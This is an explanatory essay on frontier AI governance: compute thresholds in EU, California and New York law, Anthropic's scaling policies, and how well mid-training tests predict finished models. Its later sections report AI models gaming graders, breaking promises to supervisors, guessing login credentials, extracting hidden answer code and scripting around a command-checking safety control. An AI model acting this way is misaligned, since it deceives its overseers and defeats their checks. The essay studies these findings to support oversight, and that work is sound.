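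Two companies could therefore build identical models and become frontier developers many months apart. Outsiders can't see a company's intentions, although chip contracts and budgets would be good evidence of them. The date a company becomes a frontier developer matters most if its annual revenue is above $500 million, since the law then also requires it to publish a safety framework. The date matters less if the company has already built another model above the compute threshold.

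California also requires less early notice than the EU does. A developer doesn't have to tell the state about a large training run in advance. The main disclosure for an individual model is a transparency report, due when the developer deploys it. The state also can't designate a model below the compute threshold as covered. Instead, the law requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature.

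New York's RAISE Act is now close to California's law. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute. It also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model cost more than $5 million in compute, which is nearly the reverse of the EU's approach to distillation. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, she and the legislature agreed to amend its definitions to align with California's, with a threshold of 10^26 operations and a revenue test of $500 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Larch would cross the act's compute threshold during the upgrade, as in California.

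### Earlier American thresholds

The figure of 10^26 goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to report to the federal government on models they had trained, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations. Larch's developer would have had to report its plans if they included the upgrade. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

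California's earlier bill, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, Larch's compute would have cost about $88 million by the first release and $127 million by the end of the upgrade, so Larch would have met both tests only during the upgrade. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Larch's upgrade exceeds both of these thresholds, but the released Larch was not a covered model. If a court had treated the upgrade as separate from the original training, Larch could have fallen outside both parts of the definition. SB 53 prevents this by adding later training to the total.

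Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Compute threshold | Where Larch crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 | 21% of the way through pre-training |
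| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | 63% of the way through the upgrade |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 10^26 | 63% of the way through the upgrade |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | 10^26 | During the upgrade, if it counted as the same training |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed | 10^26, plus a cost test | During the upgrade, if it counted as the same training |

### How well does compute track danger?

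Newsom's objection applies to every rule in the table. Legislators use compute to estimate risk because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It chose compute anyway because it combines a model's size and the amount of its data into one number that providers can estimate fairly easily.

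Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the fullest defence of this choice. They point out that a developer can measure compute cheaply and predict it before training, and that outsiders can check it to some extent. Few companies can afford to train above a high threshold, so most developers never have to deal with the rules. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute as an initial filter to find models that deserve a closer look, and to decide on safeguards by other means, such as tests of what the model can do. They don't claim that compute measures risk precisely.

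Sara Hooker (2024) is much more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and training methods have repeatedly let small models beat much larger ones from a year or two before, and a developer can improve a finished model in ways that add little to its training compute, so a fixed threshold will go out of date. Hooker suggests that governments wanting to use compute should let the threshold move with the field and combine it with other measures of risk.

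The K2 Team used about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train and mid-train its largest model. That is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold, yet the released model solved most of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1. To reach the threshold, the team would have had to use more than three times as much compute on reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data as it used on the two earlier stages combined. The team also trained the model on outputs from two other companies' models, and the EU's rules don't count the compute used to train those models.

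Even within one company, a more capable model can take less compute to train than an older one. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the research group Epoch AI estimated that this was true of OpenAI's newer flagship. OpenAI had focused more on post-training, which at the time gave a better return than a bigger pre-training run. Epoch expected later models to use more compute again, so this wasn't evidence that compute had stopped mattering. But a compute threshold set between the two models would have covered only GPT-4.5, the less capable one.

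Toby Ord (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, raises a different problem in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. The compute a model spends on longer reasoning once people are using it doesn't count as training compute. If Larch's developer let it reason ten times as long about each question, Larch could become much more capable while its training compute total stayed the same. Ord also discusses inference during training, where a model reasons at length and then learns from the results. Much of this compute should count under the EU's rule on private synthetic data, but California's law doesn't specify whether it counts.

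These criticisms apply more strongly to California's rule than to the EU's. In the EU, a provider above the compute threshold can try to show that its model isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. This is fairly close to the filter Heim and Koessler have in mind, although it will work only if the Commission has the staff and information to find capable models that used little compute. In California, a model below 10^26 operations isn't a frontier model however capable it is, and a developer above the threshold has no way to argue that its model is unremarkable.

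The EU's threshold covers a growing number of models that are no longer close to the frontier, and it can miss small models distilled from near-frontier ones. Raising it would exclude more of the older models, but also more of the distilled ones. A threshold of 10^26 would also leave Larch's first release outside the systemic-risk class unless the Commission designated it, and the EU would lose the notice it now gets before pre-training begins. It might be better to keep a low threshold for the notice, which costs a developer little, and make it easier for providers of unremarkable models to get out of the more expensive duties.

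## Do developers have to test a model before its training ends?

Larch's developer can work out from a compute estimate when it has to notify the European Commission, but it has to test a checkpoint to find out whether a half-trained Larch could help someone make a weapon. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to run such tests during training, at points they choose. California's law doesn't require tests during training. Anthropic used to promise tests at fixed points in a training run, but in February 2026 it replaced that rule with regular reports on models already in use.

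Developers have practical reasons to test a model before its training ends. A thief could steal a checkpoint, and staff may start using one, well before the run is over. A developer that finds a problem on day 14 of Larch's pre-training can still change its plans for the remaining six weeks.

### Effective compute

Anthropic timed its tests by effective compute, a measure of training compute that also counts gains from better methods. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a new pre-trained model has K times the effective compute of an older one if it does as well on the relevant tasks as the older model would have done with K times the training compute.

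To measure this, a developer can train several models with the old methods and different amounts of compute. It records each model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, and fits a curve to the results. It then measures a new checkpoint's loss and uses the curve to find how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach the same loss. Anthropic planned to measure loss on a weighted mix of datasets on subjects that matter for its capability thresholds, such as coding and science.

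As an invented example, suppose the curve is L = L₀ × (C / C₀)^(−0.05), where L₀ and C₀ are the baseline model's loss and training compute. Solving for the compute ratio gives

K = (L₀ / L)^20

A checkpoint with a loss 6.7% below the baseline's then has K = 4. Because the exponent is 20, a 1% error in the loss measurement makes K wrong by about 20%. Anthropic described effective compute as a fairly new concept and how to measure it as an open research question.

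### A fourfold rule during a run

Anthropic's earlier policies called for a full round of tests once a model reached four times the effective compute of the last model it had fully tested. Suppose that Larch's developer fully tested its previous model, which took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and that Larch's training methods get twice as much out of each operation. Larch then matches the previous model's effective compute after 3 × 10^24 FLOP, halfway through day 4 of pre-training, and reaches four times that amount on day 14.

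The developer also needs some assurance that the model won't become dangerous between one test and the next. Anthropic's first policy used a sixfold buffer for this. The tests had to show that a model was so far below a capability threshold that it would stay below it even with six times the effective compute. If Larch's predecessor passed such a test, the run looks like this:

| Day of pre-training | Effective compute (previous model = 1) | What happens |
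|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | Larch is due for a full test |
| 21 | 6 | The previous model's result no longer covers Larch |
| 44 | 12.6 | A month has passed since the test came due |
| 56 | 16 | Pre-training ends, and another test is due |

The buffer is larger than the gap between tests so that training can continue during testing. But compute multiplies quickly early in a run, so Larch's testers get only a week. Version 2.2, which no longer had the buffer, said that the tests and the decision based on them should ideally be finished within about a month. In that time, Larch's effective compute would more than triple. The developer would need either a buffer of almost 13-fold or a pause in training during the tests.

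If Larch passes its own test on day 14 with the sixfold buffer, the result covers it up to an effective compute of 24, which is enough for the rest of pre-training. The result might not cover the first release, because Larch would reach 26 if post-training improved it as much per operation as pre-training did.

This all assumes that dangerous abilities grow smoothly with effective compute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that they "might change suddenly with scale" as a limitation of its misalignment analysis. After a sudden jump, a sixfold buffer that seemed sufficient a week earlier could be too small.

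### From three months to six

Effective compute compares pre-trained models, so it leaves out gains from fine-tuning, better prompting and scaffolding. Anthropic had no good way to measure those gains, so it used elapsed time instead. Its first policy, from September 2023, combined the fourfold rule with tests every three months. Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the fourfold rule but otherwise required tests only after six months' worth of these other improvements.

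Anthropic made the change after finishing its latest evaluations three days past the shorter deadline, according to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It says the delay gave its teams time to improve their elicitation, but some tests still lacked basic techniques such as having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. In one domain, the teams hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk.

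The three-day delay is trivial. The missing buffer seems more serious, because a test without one gives little information about the model after another month of training. Anthropic said that its techniques couldn't predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on rough predictions. It also warned that it might need proper predictions later if abilities stopped improving so smoothly.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the 2024 revision. The three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often rather than test more thoroughly and improve their methods. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold buffer and a rule setting aside 1% of compute for elicitation, because it found that such specific methods could become outdated.

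Instead of using the buffer, Anthropic's staff informally forecast how much the results would improve with further training and elicitation before the next round of tests. The executive in charge of the policy could also order a full assessment early. If a model was just below a threshold, the executive could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

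These policies could stop a training run. Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

Under version 2.2, if a model needed the ASL-3 Security Standard, a stricter set of security measures, and Anthropic couldn't provide them immediately, the company would not train another model that was at least as capable. It would track effective compute during pre-training and pause when the new model caught up with the old one. If Larch's predecessor had needed this security and the developer hadn't finished building it, Larch's run would have stopped on day 4. Training could resume once Anthropic had put the security in place and established that it was sufficient, even if the safeguards against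 misuse by customers weren't ready, which makes sense because customers can't use the model yet.

### Reports in place of fixed tests

Anthropic dropped the fourfold rule in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and some that it uses only internally. Each report explains what the models can do, how Anthropic limits the danger, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

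The current version, 3.4, allows a report to describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. A similar duty can apply to models in internal use. But no report has to cover a model that is still in training and not yet in use. Under this policy, Larch's developer could finish all 56 days of pre-training without being required to test the model.

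Anthropic may still test a model before its training ends, and its August report describes monitoring models during training. But outsiders can no longer point to a date or an amount of compute at which a test was due and ask for the result.

In a post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explains why it rewrote the policy. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Longer studies took so much time that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous.

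Anthropic's other main reason was competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. A single company might also be unable to implement some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need at higher levels. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

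The argument about competition is a reason to weaken a promise to pause, but a much weaker reason to stop testing at fixed points, since a company can test a checkpoint without giving its rivals a lead. The argument about ambiguous results isn't a decisive reason to stop testing either, because a developer can learn from an unclear result on day 14, even if only that it should look harder. Anthropic's complaint from 2024, that frequent tests crowd out better ones, is the best argument for a looser schedule, but it would support fewer or less demanding tests during a run more than no tests at all.

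Anthropic's policy influenced other developers. According to the same post, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the policy's first version.

### Crossing a threshold between reports

Events in the second half of 2026 suggest how much can change between one report and the next. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the August report. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to a private version of the report and other confidential data, though Anthropic could redact non-public information from the published review. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

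METR published this on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold at which AI contributes to a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares two versions of the company's prospectus. In the earlier one, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in the later one it said it had done so, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

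On 9 November, the day before that filing, Anthropic had published a system card in which it said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about the company's research as a whole. The policy allows for this by counting a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. This works somewhat like the old buffer, since the company can decide that a threshold applies before it has a model that clearly crosses it. But the decision depends on a forecast that outsiders can't easily check, and Anthropic doesn't have to make one at any particular point in a training run.

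### How much can change between tests?

These intervals can be roughly estimated from a later METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (20 November 2026). METR found that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it, and METR uses the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks involve software.

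If task length doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) over t months. The table compares METR's current rate with a slower one.

| Time since the last test | Growth if length doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 7 months | 3.8-fold | 2-fold |

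A fixed testing interval becomes a weaker rule as progress accelerates because it allows more growth between tests. With a doubling time of seven months, a test every six months allows 1.8-fold growth. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, the same interval allows about 3.2-fold growth, and a developer would have to test about every three months to keep growth between tests at 1.8-fold.

The seven-month row is relevant because Anthropic allows 30 days between the date a Risk Report covers and its publication. If the next report comes out six months after the last, the public may by then be relying on a description that is seven months old. Anthropic's separate analyses of more capable new models should fill part of this gap. METR's review had a shorter delay. It appeared 113 days after the date it assessed, which is slightly longer than one doubling time.

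The best public models that METR tested now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend held, the figure would be about 48 hours after three months and 86 after six.

The length of the tasks a model can complete doesn't measure how dangerous it is. A model could double its task length without getting any better at biology, or cross an important threshold after a small gain. The trend also combines many models, while a single developer's abilities tend to jump when it produces a new model. A developer testing every three months could find no change in one test and a new generation of model in the next. This is a good reason to combine a time limit with a trigger based on training itself, as Anthropic's earlier policies did.

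### The EU's trigger points

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice allows developers to combine triggers in this way. Developers that sign it must run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points they define and justify in their safety frameworks. They can base these points on time, training compute, stages of development, who has access, the computation used for inference, or the tools a model can use. The lighter tests can be automated and don't have to meet the code's standards for full evaluations. If the results are worrying, the developer has to look more closely.

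A developer must complete a full risk assessment at least before placing the model on the market. Larch's developer could therefore run automated tests every two weeks during pre-training and save the expensive trials with human experts for the weeks before release. Another developer could propose a single trigger point at the end of pre-training. It would have to justify that choice, but the code doesn't set a minimum number of tests or a maximum increase in compute between them.

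The code also requires a safety margin, similar to Anthropic's old buffer. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must allow for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. The code gives no figure for this margin, which avoids the false precision of a sixfold rule but makes it harder to say when a developer's margin is too small.

Signatories may raise their security in steps as a model becomes more capable. Larch's developer wouldn't have to protect the first day's checkpoint as heavily as the last one. But to use this option responsibly, the developer has to know roughly how capable each checkpoint is, which is another reason to test during the run. It also has to build the stronger security early, because it can't put that security in place on the day a test shows it's needed.

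### Which rules can stop a run?

Under the code, a developer may continue developing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If it judges them unacceptable, or can foresee that they soon will be, it must reduce them before continuing. This is the clearest rule now in force that could halt a training run, although the developer judges the risks itself, using criteria from its own framework.

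| Rule | Required tests during training | Can it halt a run? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | Lighter tests at points the developer chooses | Yes, if the developer judges the risk unacceptable |
| The EU's compute notice | None | No |
| California's SB 53 | None | No |
| Anthropic's version 2.2 (replaced) | After a fourfold increase or six months | Yes, if the required security wasn't ready |
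| Anthropic's version 3.4 (in force) | None at fixed points | Only in two situations that depend on competitors |

The two situations in which Anthropic would delay development both involve models that cross its threshold for automated research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it lost its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It would then delay until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs.

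Neither promise covers the case Anthropic worries about most, a close race in which some competitors are careless. In that case, the policy requires Anthropic to report on the risk and explain its decision. If the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic says it can still pause in any situation and would strongly consider doing so.

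Anthropic has now used that freedom. In November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. At METR's rate, task length grows about 1.3-fold in six weeks.

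CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, but Amodei himself and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) refer to training. CyberScoop also quotes him on separate delays to general release and full internal deployment, and reports that Anthropic will try waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to help train later ones.

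In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls Anthropic's recent actions first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy, from July, as the newest. The company can therefore end the delay in January, or extend it, without breaking any rule it has published about when training must stop.

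## How well does a test of an early version predict the finished model?

Testing during a training run is useful only if the developer can learn something about the finished model from the results. By the time Larch goes on sale, it will have had four times as much pre-training as the day 14 checkpoint, plus several weeks of post-training and a set of tools.

If a checkpoint looks safe but the finished model turns out to be dangerous, the early test has given false reassurance, which can leave the model poorly guarded. The opposite error is a false alarm, which wastes money and time.

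### Forecasts from smaller models

Developers were trying to predict a model's abilities before the end of training well before any law depended on it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two such forecasts. The first was of GPT-4's loss, its error in predicting text. OpenAI trained small models with the same methods, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the curve

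L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the training compute, b is negative, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to it.

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. The method needs problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts. It can't predict when a model will gain an ability that the small models lack completely, which is often what a developer wants to know about a dangerous ability.

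Some trends also reverse. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, larger models did worse than smaller ones until GPT-4, which did much better. A forecast based on the smaller models would have predicted a lower score for GPT-4.

Researchers still disagree about how often such forecasts work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend. Results also depended on the setup. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores from one research group's models followed a clean trend, while scores from another's went up and down. The two groups had used different model designs and numbers of answer choices.

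Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, were more optimistic. Their team at Apple ran 130 training experiments and tested the models on 12 popular benchmarks. They found that a simple formula described the share of correct answers, Q, after correcting for lucky guesses:

−log Q = A / C^α

A and α are constants for each benchmark. The team fitted them on smaller runs and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, though the error reached 5.6 points on a set of school mathematics problems.

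To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose Larch's developer first trains two smaller models with the same methods. One uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP and scores 30% on a test, and the other uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP and scores 40%. Doubling the compute therefore cuts −log Q from 1.20 to 0.92, or by 24%. Larch's pre-training uses eight times as much compute as the second model, which is three more doublings, so the formula predicts a score of 67%. But if the smaller model's score was off by two points, the prediction moves by four or five points. A developer needs many small models to keep such errors down.

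The two studies differ partly because of what they included. Krajewski and colleagues kept the mix of training data and the ratio of data to model size fixed. When fitting the formula, they dropped any run that scored within five points of random guessing, because those scores were too noisy. Dropping them makes sense for fitting a curve, but a developer watching for a new dangerous ability may have only scores like these. Their largest models were trained with about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/250 of the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models.

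Newer methods use more information than a single curve. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on published checkpoints to predict how a model's scores will develop. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard type of curve, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) covers harder tasks, such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming, and ranks models by measuring how they process expert solutions. A ranking can help a developer choose between two training plans, but applying a capability threshold requires an estimate of how capable the model will be.

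All these methods can fail when the training data change. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have similar abilities even if their designs differ, as long as the mix of pre-training data stays fixed. Developers change the mix on purpose during mid-training, as the K2 Team did when it added more code and records of agents at work. This also affects effective compute, which Anthropic measured through loss. A curve fitted to Larch's early checkpoints may stop working when the developer starts teaching Larch to act as an agent.

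### Sudden jumps

Forecasting is hardest when an ability seems to appear all at once. Some researchers think many of these jumps come from how testers score the task. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the model gets credit only for completing all ten. If the steps are independent and equally hard, the model's success rate on the whole task is its success rate on one step raised to the tenth power.

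| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

A tester who looked only at the second column would see almost nothing for a long time and then a rapid rise, although the model had been improving steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues made this kind of argument in 2023. Others think some of these jumps are real. Krajewski and colleagues cite research that links the jumps to loss, where an ability appears only once loss falls below a certain level. Lourie and colleagues accept that changing the metric sometimes removes a jump, but cite cases where the jump remains.

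Testers can act on this without settling the dispute. They can score each step separately, since those scores may rise well before the model completes any whole task. They should also keep the all-or-nothing score, because a jump in it matters in practice even if it came from steady progress on each step. If someone needs ten correct steps to make a weapon, a model that reliably gets through six may be of little use to them, but one that gets through all ten is a serious danger.

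### What post-training and tools add

Even a perfect forecast of a model's performance at the end of pre-training would miss the effects of later training. In 2023, those effects were small on some tests. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training. Later training now makes a large difference, at least on practical tasks like those in Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the K2 Team's largest model nearly doubled its score after mid-training.

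*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) was an early attempt to measure such gains on a common scale. It measures each gain by how much more training compute the model would have needed to improve by the same amount without the new technique. If giving a model a web browser improves it as much as training it with five times the compute, the browser has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5.

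Most of the techniques examined had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. Any extra training typically used less than 1% of the original compute, though some techniques made the model much more expensive to run.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
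| Reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a second model | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Learning to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' results instead of running experiments, and they don't have high confidence in any single estimate. A technique that brings a large gain on one kind of task may bring none on another, as the last row of the table shows. Some of the techniques are now standard, so adding them to a current model would bring no further gain. But a raw checkpoint from the middle of pre-training hasn't had most of them applied yet.

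Larch's day 14 checkpoint has used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Even a technique equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute would make it perform on the relevant tasks like a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than Larch's entire pre-training run uses. A tester who tried the checkpoint without any tools could therefore underestimate what a thief could do with it that same day.

The gains can also increase with model size and training compute. Krajewski and colleagues studied programming problems where a model gets many attempts and needs only one to succeed. Extra attempts reduced −log Q faster for models with more training compute. Davidson and colleagues note that reasoning step by step typically helps larger models more. A developer that measures the benefit on a small model or an early checkpoint may therefore underestimate it for the final model.

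Post-training also makes models with similar compute harder to compare. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies that found large differences between such models after post-training, so it estimates a high boundary, close to the best performance that post-trained models reach with a given amount of compute. This boundary is more useful for safety than an average, because a developer that plans for the average will be falsely reassured whenever its post-training goes unusually well.

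### Changes in behavior during a run

A model's tendencies can change as well as its abilities. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) compared four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to know whether the model was trying to do what people intended or what its grader would reward. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, the two kinds of model act identically. The researchers separated them in three steps:

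1. They generated thousands of documents about an invented world in which the grader wants one thing and OpenAI's leadership, for example, wants the opposite.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how differently they behaved.

Most of the experiments used trivial preferences about programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. The team made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. Later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more often, whether it conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the results changed much less from one checkpoint to the next. This suggests that the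 later checkpoints hadn't simply become more likely to follow whatever was in the documents.

Another experiment tested honesty by making the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool and then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
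|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief roughly doubled the odds that the early checkpoint would break its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. The last column also shows that the late checkpoint looks more honest than the early one when it believes that its grader rewards honesty, so a tester might wrongly conclude that training had improved it.

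Reading the model's written reasoning might not have revealed the change, because on tests designed to bring out this behavior, the early and late checkpoints both reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts.

The rise was clear on only two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed on the other two, and the study followed a single training run. Later checkpoints might also have absorbed the invented documents better, but Højmark and colleagues checked this and other explanations and found that none accounted for the rise.

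Anthropic observed a different pattern in Mythos 5.1. In long coding tasks, the model wrote about a possible grader in most attempts at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate stayed roughly level after that. But this counts only written mentions, and those hardly differed between the two o3 checkpoints either. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Fable 5's unwritten reasoning about graders grew over training. Researchers detected this reasoning inside the network.

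Mistakes in training can also create bad habits partway through. Some of Mythos 5.1's computer-use exercises accidentally rewarded it for guessing login credentials, and related cheating then appeared in exercises that Anthropic had kept out of training. A test before reinforcement learning couldn't have caught this habit because the model hadn't learned it yet. Anthropic removed the faulty exercises from future runs.

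### Tested versions and released versions

Outside evaluators sometimes don't get the version that customers will use. In late 2024, OpenAI gave METR an earlier checkpoint of o1 than the one it released. METR couldn't confidently put an upper limit on even that checkpoint's abilities, because small changes to the scaffolding had raised its performance substantially and many of its failures looked fixable.

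The biology tests of Mythos 5.1 had a similar problem. Experts tested an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which Anthropic suspects was somewhat weaker than the released model in some respects. If it was, the tests erred toward understating the released model's risk. The experts reported that the snapshot offered few original ideas and showed poor strategic judgment. Anthropic relied on weaknesses like these to conclude that Mythos 5.1 fell short of Anthropic's higher threshold, which covers help with novel weapons. It saw similar weaknesses in the final model, so the conclusion may well be right, but it says the mismatch modestly lowered its confidence.

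Testing a helpful-only version can also make the public product look more dangerous than it is. Anthropic tested one on running simulated political influence campaigns, and it scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios, compared with 24.0 and 23.5 for Mythos 5's helpful-only version. The new scores fell in the range for one of Anthropic's thresholds on harmful manipulation, but the fully trained model refused to do the tasks. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the scores were close to the maximum and the targets were simulated people. Using these scores to measure the public product could cause a false alarm, though they are more relevant to what a thief could do with a version that had no refusal training.

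A test can use the right weights but the wrong settings. Gray Swan, a security company that tests Anthropic's models, found that some earlier runs labeled "without thinking" had allowed the models to think before answering, because a default setting had changed and nobody had switched thinking off.

Early snapshots sometimes predict how the finished model will behave. During internal use, Anthropic caught both a near-final snapshot and the final version of Fable 5.1 working around safety controls. In one case, the snapshot wrote a script to get around future outages of the program that checks its commands. This evidence comes from the last stage of training, when little was left to change. Anthropic looks at both the final release candidate and the trend across earlier snapshots when making decisions about risk, which is a better use of early tests than relying on any one of them.

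Having the final version doesn't guarantee a clear result either. METR (2026) tested the final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the task length that the model could manage depended on how it treated the cheating:

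- If cheating counts as failure, the estimate is 11.3 hours.
- If METR discards those attempts, it is 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400.
- If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours.

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, that gap equals more than 16 months of progress. METR didn't consider any of the figures reliable. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

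### Which tests can rule out a danger?

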